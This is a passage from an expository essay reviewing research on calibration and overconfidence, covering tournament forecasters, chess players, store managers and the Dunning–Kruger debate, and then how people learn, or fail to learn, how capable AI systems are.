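The third intervention grouped the best forecasters together. After the first year, the project took the top 2% (60 people), called them "superforecasters" and put them into five teams. In the second year they averaged 0.19 on the same measure.

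Some of this was skill they already had. A review of the project by AI Impacts, a research group, reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, and says that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. At that correlation, a group picked for its extreme results should lose about a third of its lead the following year, because part of the lead was luck. Yet *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not lose ground as expected in either of two consecutive years.

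So something besides selection probably helped the superforecasters, and it may have been the company of other good forecasters or their own effort. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. The project moved the top performers from every condition into elite teams and left no comparable group in ordinary ones, so its data can't separate these explanations.

### Did practice make anyone better?

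Each additional forecast on a question is a chance to practise, and people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate in most years. In the first year, trained people revised their forecasts more often than untrained people, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for a small part of the benefit of training. The same pattern was borderline in the third year and absent in the second and fourth.

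This doesn't establish that practice builds skill. Someone who revises often is using newer information, which improves their score even if their judgement stays the same. The people who revise most are also likely to be the most motivated. Experience across years is a better test, because returning forecasters face new questions, and the project found that veterans of earlier years did not have significantly better Brier scores than newcomers.

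There is a little evidence about which parts of the training mattered. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tag each written explanation with the principles they had used. AI Impacts notes that comparison classes were the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy. Nobody assigned forecasters to use comparison classes, so better forecasters may just like them more. But the result makes sense, because looking up how often incumbents lose office, for example, gives a forecaster information about the event itself, whereas a warning about overconfidence only helps her judge how far to trust what she already believes.

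This may also explain why the training improved resolution, as information about the subject did in Stone and Opel's art-history experiment. Mellers and colleagues found a gain in calibration too, but the evidence for resolution is much stronger. Chance alone would produce differences in calibration as large as those between the training groups about one time in 25 in the first year, and just under one time in 20 in the second. For resolution, the figure was below one in 1,000 in both years.

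### How well calibrated the forecasters were

Moore and colleagues examined calibration directly, using 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people, excluding superforecasters, made on 344 questions during the first three years. They compared the probability that forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred.

On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 points. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as 3%.) Earlier studies, mostly in laboratories, had found an average gap of about 9 points.

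| Condition | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training and teamwork reduced overconfidence in different ways. Training lowered confidence by about 1.5 points and raised accuracy by a little under one point, so lower confidence accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction. Compared with working alone, teamwork raised confidence by nearly a point but accuracy by more than two.

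The effect of teamwork on overconfidence is less certain than the effect of training. Training more than halved the overconfidence of people working alone, from 4.3 points to 2.0, a statistically significant difference. Among untrained people, overconfidence was lower in teams (2.8) than alone (4.3), but that difference was not statistically significant.

Like Friedman's officials, these volunteers needed to be more cautious. Moore and colleagues found that training reduced their overconfidence by about the same amount throughout the year, a much longer benefit than anyone has shown for Friedman's two-minute warning. The training materials also discussed excess caution, which the course that Kelly and Mandel tested largely neglected. But nobody tried the tournament's training on people who were underconfident to begin with, so it's unclear whether it would have raised their confidence.

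Average overconfidence was small, but the larger errors were concentrated at the top of the scale. Forecasters said they were 100% certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of these came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made at 95%. If every forecast counts equally, the 100% forecasts contributed about 1.2 percentage points (7.8% of the 16-point gap) to average overconfidence, more than half of the total.

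Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when people made them in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. They attribute this to forecasters failing to update their forecasts. Moore and colleagues suggest that some forecasters were gambling on an exceptionally good score.

As a question's deadline approached and information came in, the tournament forecasters' confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate, so the small excess of confidence they started with never went away. Avoiding a larger gap was still an achievement, because new information can easily raise confidence faster than accuracy. In a 1965 experiment by Oskamp, psychologists who read more of a patient's life history grew more confident in their diagnoses without becoming correspondingly more accurate.

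### Did keeping score cause the good calibration?

People often credit scorekeeping for the forecasters' performance. Mellers and colleagues point out that their forecasters, like weather forecasters and bridge players, received clear feedback and had a long time to learn from it. Moore and colleagues "strongly suspect" that the quality and regularity of the feedback mattered.

The tournament data show what training and teamwork add for people who are already being scored. They can't isolate the effect of scoring itself, because everyone in all four conditions received Brier scores.

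Forecasters were also well calibrated early on, which is evidence against the scores being the main cause. In the first month of the first year, they were 59.0% confident and 57.0% correct. The project didn't calculate any scores until ten questions had closed, so most of those forecasts probably came from people who had seen few scores or none.

Calibration also did not improve with experience. Forecasters in their first, second and third years were about equally well calibrated. This comparison left out the superforecasters, who included some of the best veterans, but probably too few to hide a large improvement. Moore and colleagues say in their results that calibration improved between the start and end of a tournament year, but in their discussion they say they found no such improvement. Scores may still have helped people stay well calibrated, and Moore and colleagues raise the possibility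 that feedback preserved the benefits of training.

The scores were also poor feedback on calibration. Forecasters saw their average Brier score and a leaderboard, which, like the bonus figures in the blood-cell experiment, didn't show them in which direction they erred. A single result can even be misleading. One question in 2011 was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the historical rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without a death. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

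In the fourth year, which Moore and colleagues' data don't cover, the project did include a group that got no scores or other feedback on their accuracy or methods. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for a scored group on the same platform.

That large difference is hard to interpret. Only the scored group received training, which took about 15 minutes, although in a separate comparison training made no difference to the accuracy of such averages. In its own account, the project contradicts itself on whether it assigned people to the unscored group at random, and it concedes that the two groups were poorly matched. People who get no scores may also return less often to revise their forecasts, and out-of-date forecasts raise the Brier score even if everyone judges their own certainty well.

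In a second, more informative experiment that year, the project randomly assigned some forecasters to be judged only on accuracy and others to be judged on the quality of their explanations and working habits. The accuracy group received new Brier scores about three times a month. The other group learned how each question turned out, but didn't see their Brier scores until the season was over.

Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those who got regular scores did better on later ones, as one would expect if people learn from their scores. The overall difference between individuals was small, about 0.02 on the 0-to-2 scale. The groups also had different goals, since one was trying to be accurate and the other to explain itself well, so the advantage could come from the incentive rather than the information in the scores. Because the project reported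 only overall accuracy, we can't tell from the experiment whether anyone became better *calibrated*.

### The people and the questions

The way the project selected forecasters might explain why even untrained people working alone were only 4 points overconfident, if the scores don't. The project recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a degree and about two hours of tests before anyone could start. Most forecasters then spent several hours a week on the questions, for $150 in the first year and $250 in later years. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of them, reports that they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

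Random assignment makes the comparisons between conditions fair, but only for people like the participants. It doesn't show that the same training would halve overconfidence in an ordinary office, or that a typical employee would start at 4 points.

Forecasters also chose which questions to answer. Anyone working alone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in the same condition, so they had reason to answer only when they expected to beat the median. The third-year training advised people to pick questions where they had an advantage. Knowing which questions to skip is a useful skill, but the calibration figures therefore cover only the questions people chose to answer.

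IARPA rejected questions if the answer looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. This left the difficult questions, on which people are usually more overconfident, so the good calibration is more impressive. But the questions also had short deadlines and clear answers, and an older study suggests that people are much less overconfident on such questions. In Tetlock's long-running survey of political experts, published in 2005, average overconfidence was 12 points, but it ranged from over 20 points for long-term forecasts within the experts' own fields to about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside them.

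Those experts had neither training in probability nor timely feedback, yet on short-term questions outside their specialities they were about as well calibrated as the tournament's forecasters. This shows that a 3-point gap can appear without anybody keeping score. It doesn't prove that the short deadlines explain the experts' calibration, since the two studies used different people and questions.

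The answer format may also have helped. Forecasters had to give a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%, so they couldn't lean towards both a statement and its opposite, as Friedman's officials did.

### A smaller tournament with a calibration app

Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a college football forecasting tournament with business students. It looks like a useful check on these findings because the subject was far from geopolitics and the students trained on an interactive app without an instructor. Students who had the more challenging training had better Brier scores and better calibration. The researchers see this as a sign that general calibration training can carry over to a subject it doesn't cover.

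The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is much weaker evidence than the Good Judgment Project's experiments. Matching similar students makes the comparison fairer, but it can't remove differences that nobody measured, such as how seriously a student took the contest. Each student made 52 forecasts, so estimates of individual calibration are also very uncertain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the effect modest and say the results should count only as a "proof of concept" until further studies test whether the app works and why.

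## Why do some people misjudge their ability after years of accurate feedback?

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters received scores for at most four years, and those scores didn't show them which way they erred. Chess players get clearer feedback for much longer. Officials update a player's rating after every tournament and display it beside the player's name. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025) studied tournament players aged 5 to 88. On average, they had played in tournaments for nearly 19 years, yet still put their ability 89 points above their ratings.

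Patrick Heck and his three co-authors asked players for their current official rating and the rating that would reflect their true ability. According to Young (2025), in a summary for the British Psychological Society, players generally knew their official rating, so they hadn't simply forgotten it. About 29% thought it was accurate, 14% thought it was too high, and the remaining 57% thought they deserved a higher one.

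An Elo rating is in effect a prediction about results. If a player's rating is d points above an opponent's, her expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 89 points gives about 0.625, so the average player was claiming to outscore an equal by about 5 to 3. (The paper's abstract puts it at "nearly 2 to 1".)

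The players also predicted the scores of imaginary ten-game matches. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, those with average ratings expected to win six games out of ten against an equally rated opponent, and weaker players expected to win even more. These predictions are clearer evidence of overconfidence than the players' estimates of their "true ability", because two equally rated players can't both win six games out of ten against each other. A player could take "true ability" to mean the chess she plays on her best days, and then an estimate above her rating wouldn't be a mistake.

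Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to remove the bias seen with imaginary matches, where wrong answers have no consequences. In *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) offered players at a Portuguese chess open up to €10 for predicting where they would finish. On average, the players still placed themselves 6 to 7 percentiles too high.

### Do ratings lag behind improving players?

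A player who has improved recently may be right that her rating is too low. After a game, the Elo system changes her rating by:

K × (actual score − expected score)

K is a constant that sets how quickly ratings move. Suppose K is 20, a common value, and a player is 89 points better than her rating. Against opponents who share her rating, she scores 0.625 per game instead of the predicted 0.5, so at first she gains 2.5 points a game. The gains shrink as her rating approaches her real strength. After about 25 games the gap has halved, and after 100 games only about 5 points remain.

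A lag of 89 points should therefore mostly disappear in a year of regular play. Heck and colleagues found that, a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed. Ratings fluctuate around a player's real strength, so if all the claims had been right and everyone had played enough games, about half of them should have been at or above their claimed rating.

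The 11.3% is only an approximate count of the players who were right. It leaves out players who gained 60 of the 89 points or who hardly played that year, and it includes players who got better only after the survey. Still, a rating most plausibly lags behind ability among children and beginners, who improve quickly, whereas Heck and colleagues found signs of overconfidence in every sociodemographic group they studied.

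It's also possible that people who come to see themselves as weak players give up tournament chess, which would leave more optimistic players to answer surveys. In that case, feedback may have corrected many players who quit before the survey, but it didn't correct most of those who stayed.

### Managers who saw a league table every quarter

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) reports a similar problem in a study of 239 store managers at a chain of food and beverage shops. Every quarter, the company ranked its managers on profits, sales growth, customer service and a regional manager's evaluation. Each manager received the full ranking and discussed it with a superior. The ranking also determined a bonus, typically about 22% of base salary for the quarter.

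In late 2015, the managers bet on which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in, and a correct bet paid about $22. Of these bets, 47% were too high, 17% too low and 35% right.

The managers could have made those errors without being biased, because luck affects the rankings. Managers who finished in the top fifth one quarter did so again the next quarter only 43% of the time. A statistical test on the errors alone couldn't rule out that the managers had reasoned correctly from information the researchers didn't have.

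Huffman and colleagues therefore compared the bets with what each manager's record would have predicted. Among 77 managers with long records, 48% bet on a higher fifth than a statistical model predicted from eight past results, and 21% bet on a lower one. The imbalance was similar (43% higher, 25% lower) when the prediction was simply the fifth in which each manager had finished most often.

Experience did not make the managers' predictions more accurate. Those with less than two years in the job were right 35.7% of the time, and those with more experience were right 35.2% of the time. Yet the researchers calculated that two years of results should be enough to correct even quite extreme overconfidence in someone who weighs the results properly.

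Still, the managers had some idea of how good they were, since higher bets went with better results (a correlation of 0.47). Among those who finished in the bottom fifth, about 51% had predicted the middle fifth or better. Huffman and colleagues compare this with a study of truckers who took a numeracy test, in which 95% of the bottom fifth made the same mistake. The managers were wrong less often, but the jobs and tasks differ too much for the comparison to show what feedback contributed.

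### Remembering a better result

In the same session, the managers tried to recall the rank they had received about two months earlier, and earned $1.50 if they came within ten places. Fifty-six percent remembered a rank more than ten places too good, and 24% remembered one more than ten places too bad. The average error was over 30 places in the manager's favour, at a company with fewer than 300 stores.

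Ordinary forgetting wouldn't produce this result. People who forget their rank and guess something near the middle will overestimate it if they did badly and underestimate it if they did well, so the errors should roughly cancel out. But the best managers remembered their ranks accurately, and when managers in the middle erred, they mostly remembered a rank that was too high.

Managers with flattering memories were also about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the next ranking, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only 75 people. Huffman and colleagues see this as a sign of motivated beliefs, which people hold partly because they are pleasant or help them work harder. In support, they note that memories were least biased for a part of the bonus that depended on all the stores in an area, and so reflected individual performance less. Overconfidence also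 seems to have done the managers little harm, since those who were overconfident ranked neither better nor worse overall than the others in later quarters.

But the link could run the other way. A manager who has forgotten her rank but is sure she is good at her job will naturally guess a good one. An experiment by Zimmermann (2020), which Huffman and colleagues cite, at least shows that the distortion develops over time. People remembered feedback on a cognitive test accurately straight afterwards, but their memories were biased a month later.

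In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, investors recalled the returns on their most important recent trades and then looked up the real figures. They remembered better returns than they had earned, and those with the largest errors were more overconfident and traded more often.

But distorted memory can't be the whole explanation, because the chess players knew their ratings. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, tested this more directly at a local bridge club. Over two months, players predicted their results before each session and afterwards learned how accurate they had been. They knew how good they were compared with the others and remembered their past results without bias, but their predictions were still too high. Simons suggests that people can know their record and still expect to do better this time.

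This seems to conflict with Kelly and Mandel, who include experienced bridge players among well-calibrated experts. Both findings can be right if players judge the cards better than their own ability.

### Blaming bad luck

People can also remember a bad result accurately but explain it away. A chess player might blame a loss on a headache, or on a blunder she would never normally make. The excuse may be true, but she will keep misjudging her ability if she doesn't look equally hard for good luck in her wins.

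Imagine a player who wins half of her games against equals, with no draws. She revises her opinion of herself much as the Elo system would, except that she gives each loss only a fraction, c, of its proper weight. Let q be the share of games she expects to win. Each win raises her estimate in proportion to 1 − q, and each loss lowers it in proportion to c × q. Wins and losses are equally common, so her estimate settles where 1 − q = cq, which gives:

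q = 1 / (1 + c)

If a chess player who wins half of her games gives losses their full weight, she correctly expects to win half. If she gives them 60% of their weight, she expects to win 62.5%, which corresponds to overestimating her rating by about 89 points, the average chess player's error. More games won't help, because she will discount the new losses too.

This shows only that a modest bias could have a permanent effect. Huffman and colleagues cite an experiment by Eil and Rao (2011) in which people responded more to good news about themselves than to bad, but say that such experiments have had mixed results overall.

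Comparing poker and chess players gives a rough test of whether blaming luck causes overconfidence, because luck matters more in poker and losers can more plausibly blame it. Park and Santos-Pinto found that poker players overestimated their finishing position by 7 to 10 percentiles, only slightly more than the 6 to 7 for chess players. If blaming luck were the main cause, I would expect a bigger difference. But poker players also knew less about their opponents, so luck wasn't the only difference between the two groups.

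Some people may discount all feedback, good or bad. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes research by Mannes and Moore in which the participants who were most confident in their estimates adjusted them least after learning how accurate they had been. Discounting all feedback would only slow learning, whereas ignoring just the bad news can stop it.

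### Seeing only the results of what you chose

Sometimes the feedback is incomplete because people see only the results of the options they chose. Suppose 70 out of 100 applicants would do well in a job, and an employer whose judgement is no better than chance hires 20 of them. About 14 of the 20 will do well. The employer sees a 70% success rate and may conclude that she is a good judge of people, but the applicants she rejected would have succeeded at about the same rate.

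In terms of Murphy's decomposition, the employer can find out whether she is calibrated about the people she hires, but not her resolution, because that depends on the success rate among the people she turned away. Similarly, a software developer who does a task with an AI assistant doesn't see how long the task would have taken by hand.

The argument for this mechanism is mostly arithmetic like this, and the mechanism explains little about why the chess players or the managers misjudged their ability. Chess ratings count losses as well as wins, and the managers received the ranking every quarter, however badly they had done. People might still avoid looking closely at bad results, and Huffman and colleagues mention economic models in which people protect their confidence this way.

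### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings like the employer's "wicked". Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that a kind environment provides accurate and reliable feedback, while in a wicked one the feedback is missing or biased. Hogarth's example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) use similar ideas to work out when to trust a professional's intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options. Kahneman, by contrast, had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, even though the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

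They agreed on two conditions: the environment must be predictable enough to contain regularities, and the person must have had a chance to learn them. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

Chess meets both conditions about as well as any human activity. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and strong players spend about a decade learning to recognise tens of thousands of patterns. So an experienced master's feeling that a move is good is worth taking seriously.

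The chess study also suggests that people can learn a skill from an environment without learning how skilled they are. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern judgements about the task, such as which move to play, rather than a player's judgement of her own strength. They do warn that subjective experience is a poor guide to accuracy. Kahneman remained confident in his assessments of individual candidates despite the statistics from the training school.

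A chess rating measures how well someone plays, but not how well they predict their own results. Players don't normally write down their expected score before each tournament and compare a year of these predictions with what happened. That comparison would be performance feedback, the kind that quickly improved calibration in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, so the chess study doesn't show that such feedback fails. The bridge players are stronger evidence that it can fail, because they did get feedback on their predictions and stayed overconfident, though they got it one session at a time and for only two months.

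### Do the least skilled really overestimate most?

Heck and colleagues found that low-rated players overestimated themselves the most and that top-rated players were well calibrated. This pattern is known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, after a 1999 paper in which Kruger and Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge needed to notice that they lack it.

Critics object that the same pattern can appear even if everyone knows their own ability exactly. Suppose 60% of the variation in test scores reflects ability and the rest is luck. People who score 20 points below average are, on average, only 12 points below in ability, because bad luck accounts for the other 8. If they state their ability correctly, they look overconfident by 8 points. People who score 20 points above average look underconfident by the same amount. This effect is called regression to the mean. Simons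 cites Krueger and Mueller (2002) for the objection.

Park and Santos-Pinto add that percentile scales have a bottom and a top. Someone in the bottom few per cent has little room to guess too low, so any error is likely to be an overestimate.

Chess ratings are much less vulnerable to both objections. Few players are near a limit of the Elo scale, and a rating reflects many games, so luck affects it less than it affects a single test. Suppose ratings are typically wrong by 50 points and players' real strengths have a standard deviation of 300. Players rated 400 points below average would then be better than their ratings by only about 11 points on average, far less than the typical overestimate of 89. And if low ratings were mostly bad luck, many more overconfident players should have reached, within a year, the rating they claimed.

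The pattern looks real in chess, but Kruger and Dunning's explanation looks less convincing. Weak chess players can see from their ratings that they are weak. The less skilled bridge players also knew where they stood but were still the most overconfident. Simons concludes that people can show the effect without being ignorant of their relative skill, and that optimism may sometimes be the cause.

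APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* nevertheless presents the chess findings as a clear illustration of the original explanation. That could be right, because a weak player may know her rating but fail to see the mistakes that produced it, so her losses look like accidents. Weak players would then discount their losses more than strong players do, and would overestimate themselves more. Researchers could test this by asking players why they lost particular games and comparing their answers with a chess program's analysis.

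## Do people learn from use how capable an AI system is?

Chess players and store managers like to think well of themselves, which may be one reason why years of results fail to correct them. Someone who uses an AI system has less to protect. If it gets a third of her questions wrong, that reflects badly on its developer and hardly at all on her. Even so, a perfectly rational user can need dozens of results to learn the system's real success rate.

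### How fast a user should learn

A standard rule from Bayesian statistics gives the belief that a user should hold after seeing a system succeed c times and fail f times:

updated belief = (S·p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the success rate the user expected beforehand, and S is the weight of that expectation, measured in imaginary earlier trials. A user with p = 0.9 and S = 10 reasons as if she had already seen nine of ten attempts succeed.

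Suppose the system's true success rate is 60%, and successes come at exactly that rate. After ten trials she has seen six successes, so she should estimate the success rate at (9 + 6)/20, or 75%. The table continues the example and adds a user who starts with the same expectation but holds it more firmly.

| Trials seen | Belief if S = 10 | Belief if S = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
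| 30 | 0.675 | 0.79 |
| 90 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

After n trials, the share of the original error that remains is S/(S + n). With S = 10, the first 10 trials remove half of the error, and halving it again takes another 20. Luck can slow the correction further. A system with a 60% success rate will succeed at least eight times out of ten about 17% of the time, and a user who sees such a run should still estimate its success rate at 85% or more.

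Someone who expects a lot from a system learns mostly from its mistakes, so she learns little if she doesn't notice them. For example, the first user's belief should rise only from 90% to 91% if her first trial succeeds, but fall to 82% if it fails.

The formula assumes that the success rate stays fixed (a new version of the model can make old results misleading), that the tasks are all of one kind, and that the user can tell whether each attempt succeeded. Experimenters can arrange all three conditions in a laboratory.

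### Ten answers at a time

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant with prewritten answers. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant saw ten of its answers per task. Before each answer, they chose whether to rely on the assistant or answer for themselves. Afterwards, they saw the correct answer and stated the probability that the assistant would get the next one right.

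The researchers estimated S by asking people what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Under the formula, those two beliefs should differ by 1/(S + 1). For someone who says 91% and 82%, the difference is 9 percentage points, so S is about 10. Where the answers weren't coherent, the researchers mostly assumed that S was 10.

People's stated beliefs moved in the right direction, but not far enough. The slope was 0.494, so when the formula required a change of 10 points, the average report changed by about 5.

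A later reanalysis of the same data, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), found that this average mixes two kinds of response. After 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, people didn't change their stated belief. Among the stated beliefs that did change, the slope was 0.949, close to the ideal of 1.

People can change their beliefs without changing what they report, so Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people ignore two-thirds of the evidence and learn almost perfectly from the rest. If a user with S = 10 is 75% confident before the tenth answer, her confidence should rise by 1.25 points if the answer is right and fall by 3.75 if it is wrong. If she reports her confidence to the nearest ten, she will often leave the slider where it was, even though she has learned exactly what she should. Other users may leave it there because they are tired or see no point in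 reporting a one-point change.

Rounding also distorts the slope among the reports that moved. If a user's belief falls by two points after each of five answers, as it should, her rounded report may stay the same four times and then drop by ten. Anyone who looked only at the report that moved would think she had reacted five times too strongly. So the 0.949 doesn't measure how well people learn either.

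Still, rounding probably can't explain the whole shortfall, because it leaves many reports unchanged without halving the average response. In that example, the reports fall by ten points over five answers, just as the belief does, so the average slope is about right.

The participants' final errors also suggest real under-learning. People who moved their report at least once in the 30 trials started each task about 30.5 points away from the assistant's true accuracy and finished 21.1 points away, removing about a third of their error. Each block of ten answers matched the assistant's true accuracy exactly, so someone who followed the formula with S = 10 would have removed half. People who never moved their report finished 29.5 points away, although the feedback they saw was just as surprising.

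Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. A participant who finished one task 10 points more confident in the assistant began the next about 3 to 4 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, since the tasks were unrelated. That seems a little harsh, because people knew they were dealing with the same assistant and couldn't have known that the experimenters had set its accuracy separately for each task. But carrying confidence over in this way can mislead users of real systems, whose success rates also differ between tasks.

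### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

To predict how well a system will do on a new task, users need some idea of which tasks are difficult for it, and the most obvious guide is what people find difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call relying on this guide "human projection". They first checked the guide against ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, on 414 school mathematics problems. The model got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and how hard people found a problem had no relationship to whether the model got it right.

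Participants nevertheless expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people found harder. When the share of people who failed a problem rose by 10 points, participants' confidence in another person fell by about 6.5 points, and their confidence in ChatGPT fell by about 3.2. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, although every failure on these problems should have counted the same. Their reaction would be sensible when judging a person, because a pupil who can't add probably can't do algebra.

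A longer experiment tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI system, and after each one they learned whether their choice had succeeded. People got 78% of the easy problems right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system got 66% of each kind right. The best policy was therefore to give the AI system only the hard problems, but by the end about a quarter of participants wanted to give it every problem. Dreyfuss and Raux explain this as projection, meaning that participants assumed an AI system that beats people on hard problems must also beat them on easy ones.

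However, many participants may have had no good reason to change their minds. Sixty decisions provide less evidence than they seem to. Someone who divided the 30 easy problems evenly would have seen 15 results from people and 15 from the AI system. The difference between two success rates based on so few results has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, more than the true difference of 12. The mistake also had little effect on the number of correct answers. Giving the AI system all of the final 20 problems would produce about 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy.

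A comparison between two groups gives stronger evidence of projection. Half of the participants saw an AI system with a name and human-like typing, and the others saw the same system described as a "black box". In the black-box group, 15% gave the system every task and 73% found the best policy, compared with 34% and 55% in the human-like group. Both groups could learn from the same success rates, so the human-like presentation must have changed how people interpreted the results or what they expected at the start.

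Projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that answers parenting questions. All the answers were useless, but some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where in the car to install a child seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, like an answer about baby food. The stranger mistakes lowered parents' belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. The chatbot gave good answers most of the time, so the parents who turned it down probably missed something useful.

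How hard a task is for people is sometimes a useful guide to how likely an AI system is to fail at it. The idea of a time horizon depends on AI systems failing more often at tasks that take skilled people longer. Where this pattern holds, a user who takes some account of human difficulty will predict the system's performance better than one who ignores it. But she can't tell from a handful of results whether it holds for her task.

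### Descriptions that outlast a first session

Most people have heard something about a model before they try it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Beforehand, each person read a page about the model they would use. A third read an accurate description, a third read a description of a better model, and the rest read a description of a worse one.

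Before they started, people who had read a description of a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a worse one. After they had generated an image, written a message to an employer and made up funny acronyms, the difference was smaller but still there. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of their work, which depended on the model they had actually used.

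Morabito and colleagues see the remaining difference as a failure of experience to correct expectations, but the updating formula predicts one even among perfectly rational people. Two users who see the same results, and give their different expectations the same weight, should keep S/(S + n) of their original disagreement. With S = 10 and three trials, that is 77%. This figure is only a rough guide, because ratings on a seven-point scale aren't probabilities and each task involved several exchanges with the model. Even so, we shouldn't expect three tasks to erase the effect of a description.

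The paper's other main finding, which at first seems more troubling, is that how well people did on the tasks didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed. Their opinions improved if they had become more confident about working with the model or felt that it had exceeded their expectations, though feeling that is nearly the same as having a better opinion of it.

But the measure of quality was noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated only at about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. This could easily hide a real link between quality and opinion. The procedure also included no step at which participants learned their scores, so they had to judge for themselves whether an acronym was funny. The study is better evidence that people can't easily see a model's quality in open-ended work than that they ignore quality when they can see it.

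An inflated description of an AI system does more damage when people put in less effort because of it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) mathematically models a worker who divides limited time between projects and has an AI system's help on each. If the worker judges the system correctly, a more capable one always improves their joint results. If she overrates it, she spends too little time on each project, and over some range a more capable system can make the results worse. If she underrates it, more capable systems still improve the results, but more slowly. The paper is theoretical and presents no data, and it takes the worker's misjudgement as given. In practice, much depends on whether she would notice the poor results and change her mind.

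### Savings that users can't see

Users can often check whether an answer is right, but not how much time the AI system saved them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 2,691 people. The experiments used GPT-4o and tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding two numbers or writing a thank-you message.

People predicted that the AI system would save them 55.7 seconds per task on average. It saved them 7.5 seconds, a saving small enough that it could be due to chance.

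| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |

People knew roughly how long they would need on their own, so nearly all of the error was in their predictions of how long they would need with the AI system. They seem to have overlooked the work of using it. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds on average, more than they had predicted for the whole task. On the easier versions of the tasks, people were 10 seconds slower with the AI system than without it.

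In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether practice corrects the illusion, and found that a little experience with the AI system made people's judgement worse. They had some people do two tasks with the system and others do two tasks alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it for two more easy tasks. Those who had used the system chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Working alone was faster, but those who had used the system were less inclined to agree that it was.

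The change in judgement was modest, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Because people rated their agreement with a statement, it isn't clear by how many seconds their estimates changed. Some of the later use may have been habit. The experiment also measured everything within one session, on tasks where mistakes had no consequences. But it does show how experience can mislead people when they have nothing to compare it with. The timer was hidden, and people in the first group had just done two tasks in only one way.

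Other users may stop collecting evidence too early. Qi and Wang cite a mathematical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan (2026), which finds that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough. For instance, a supervisor who overrules a machine whenever they disagree may never find out how often it would have been right.

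### Sixteen developers who felt faster

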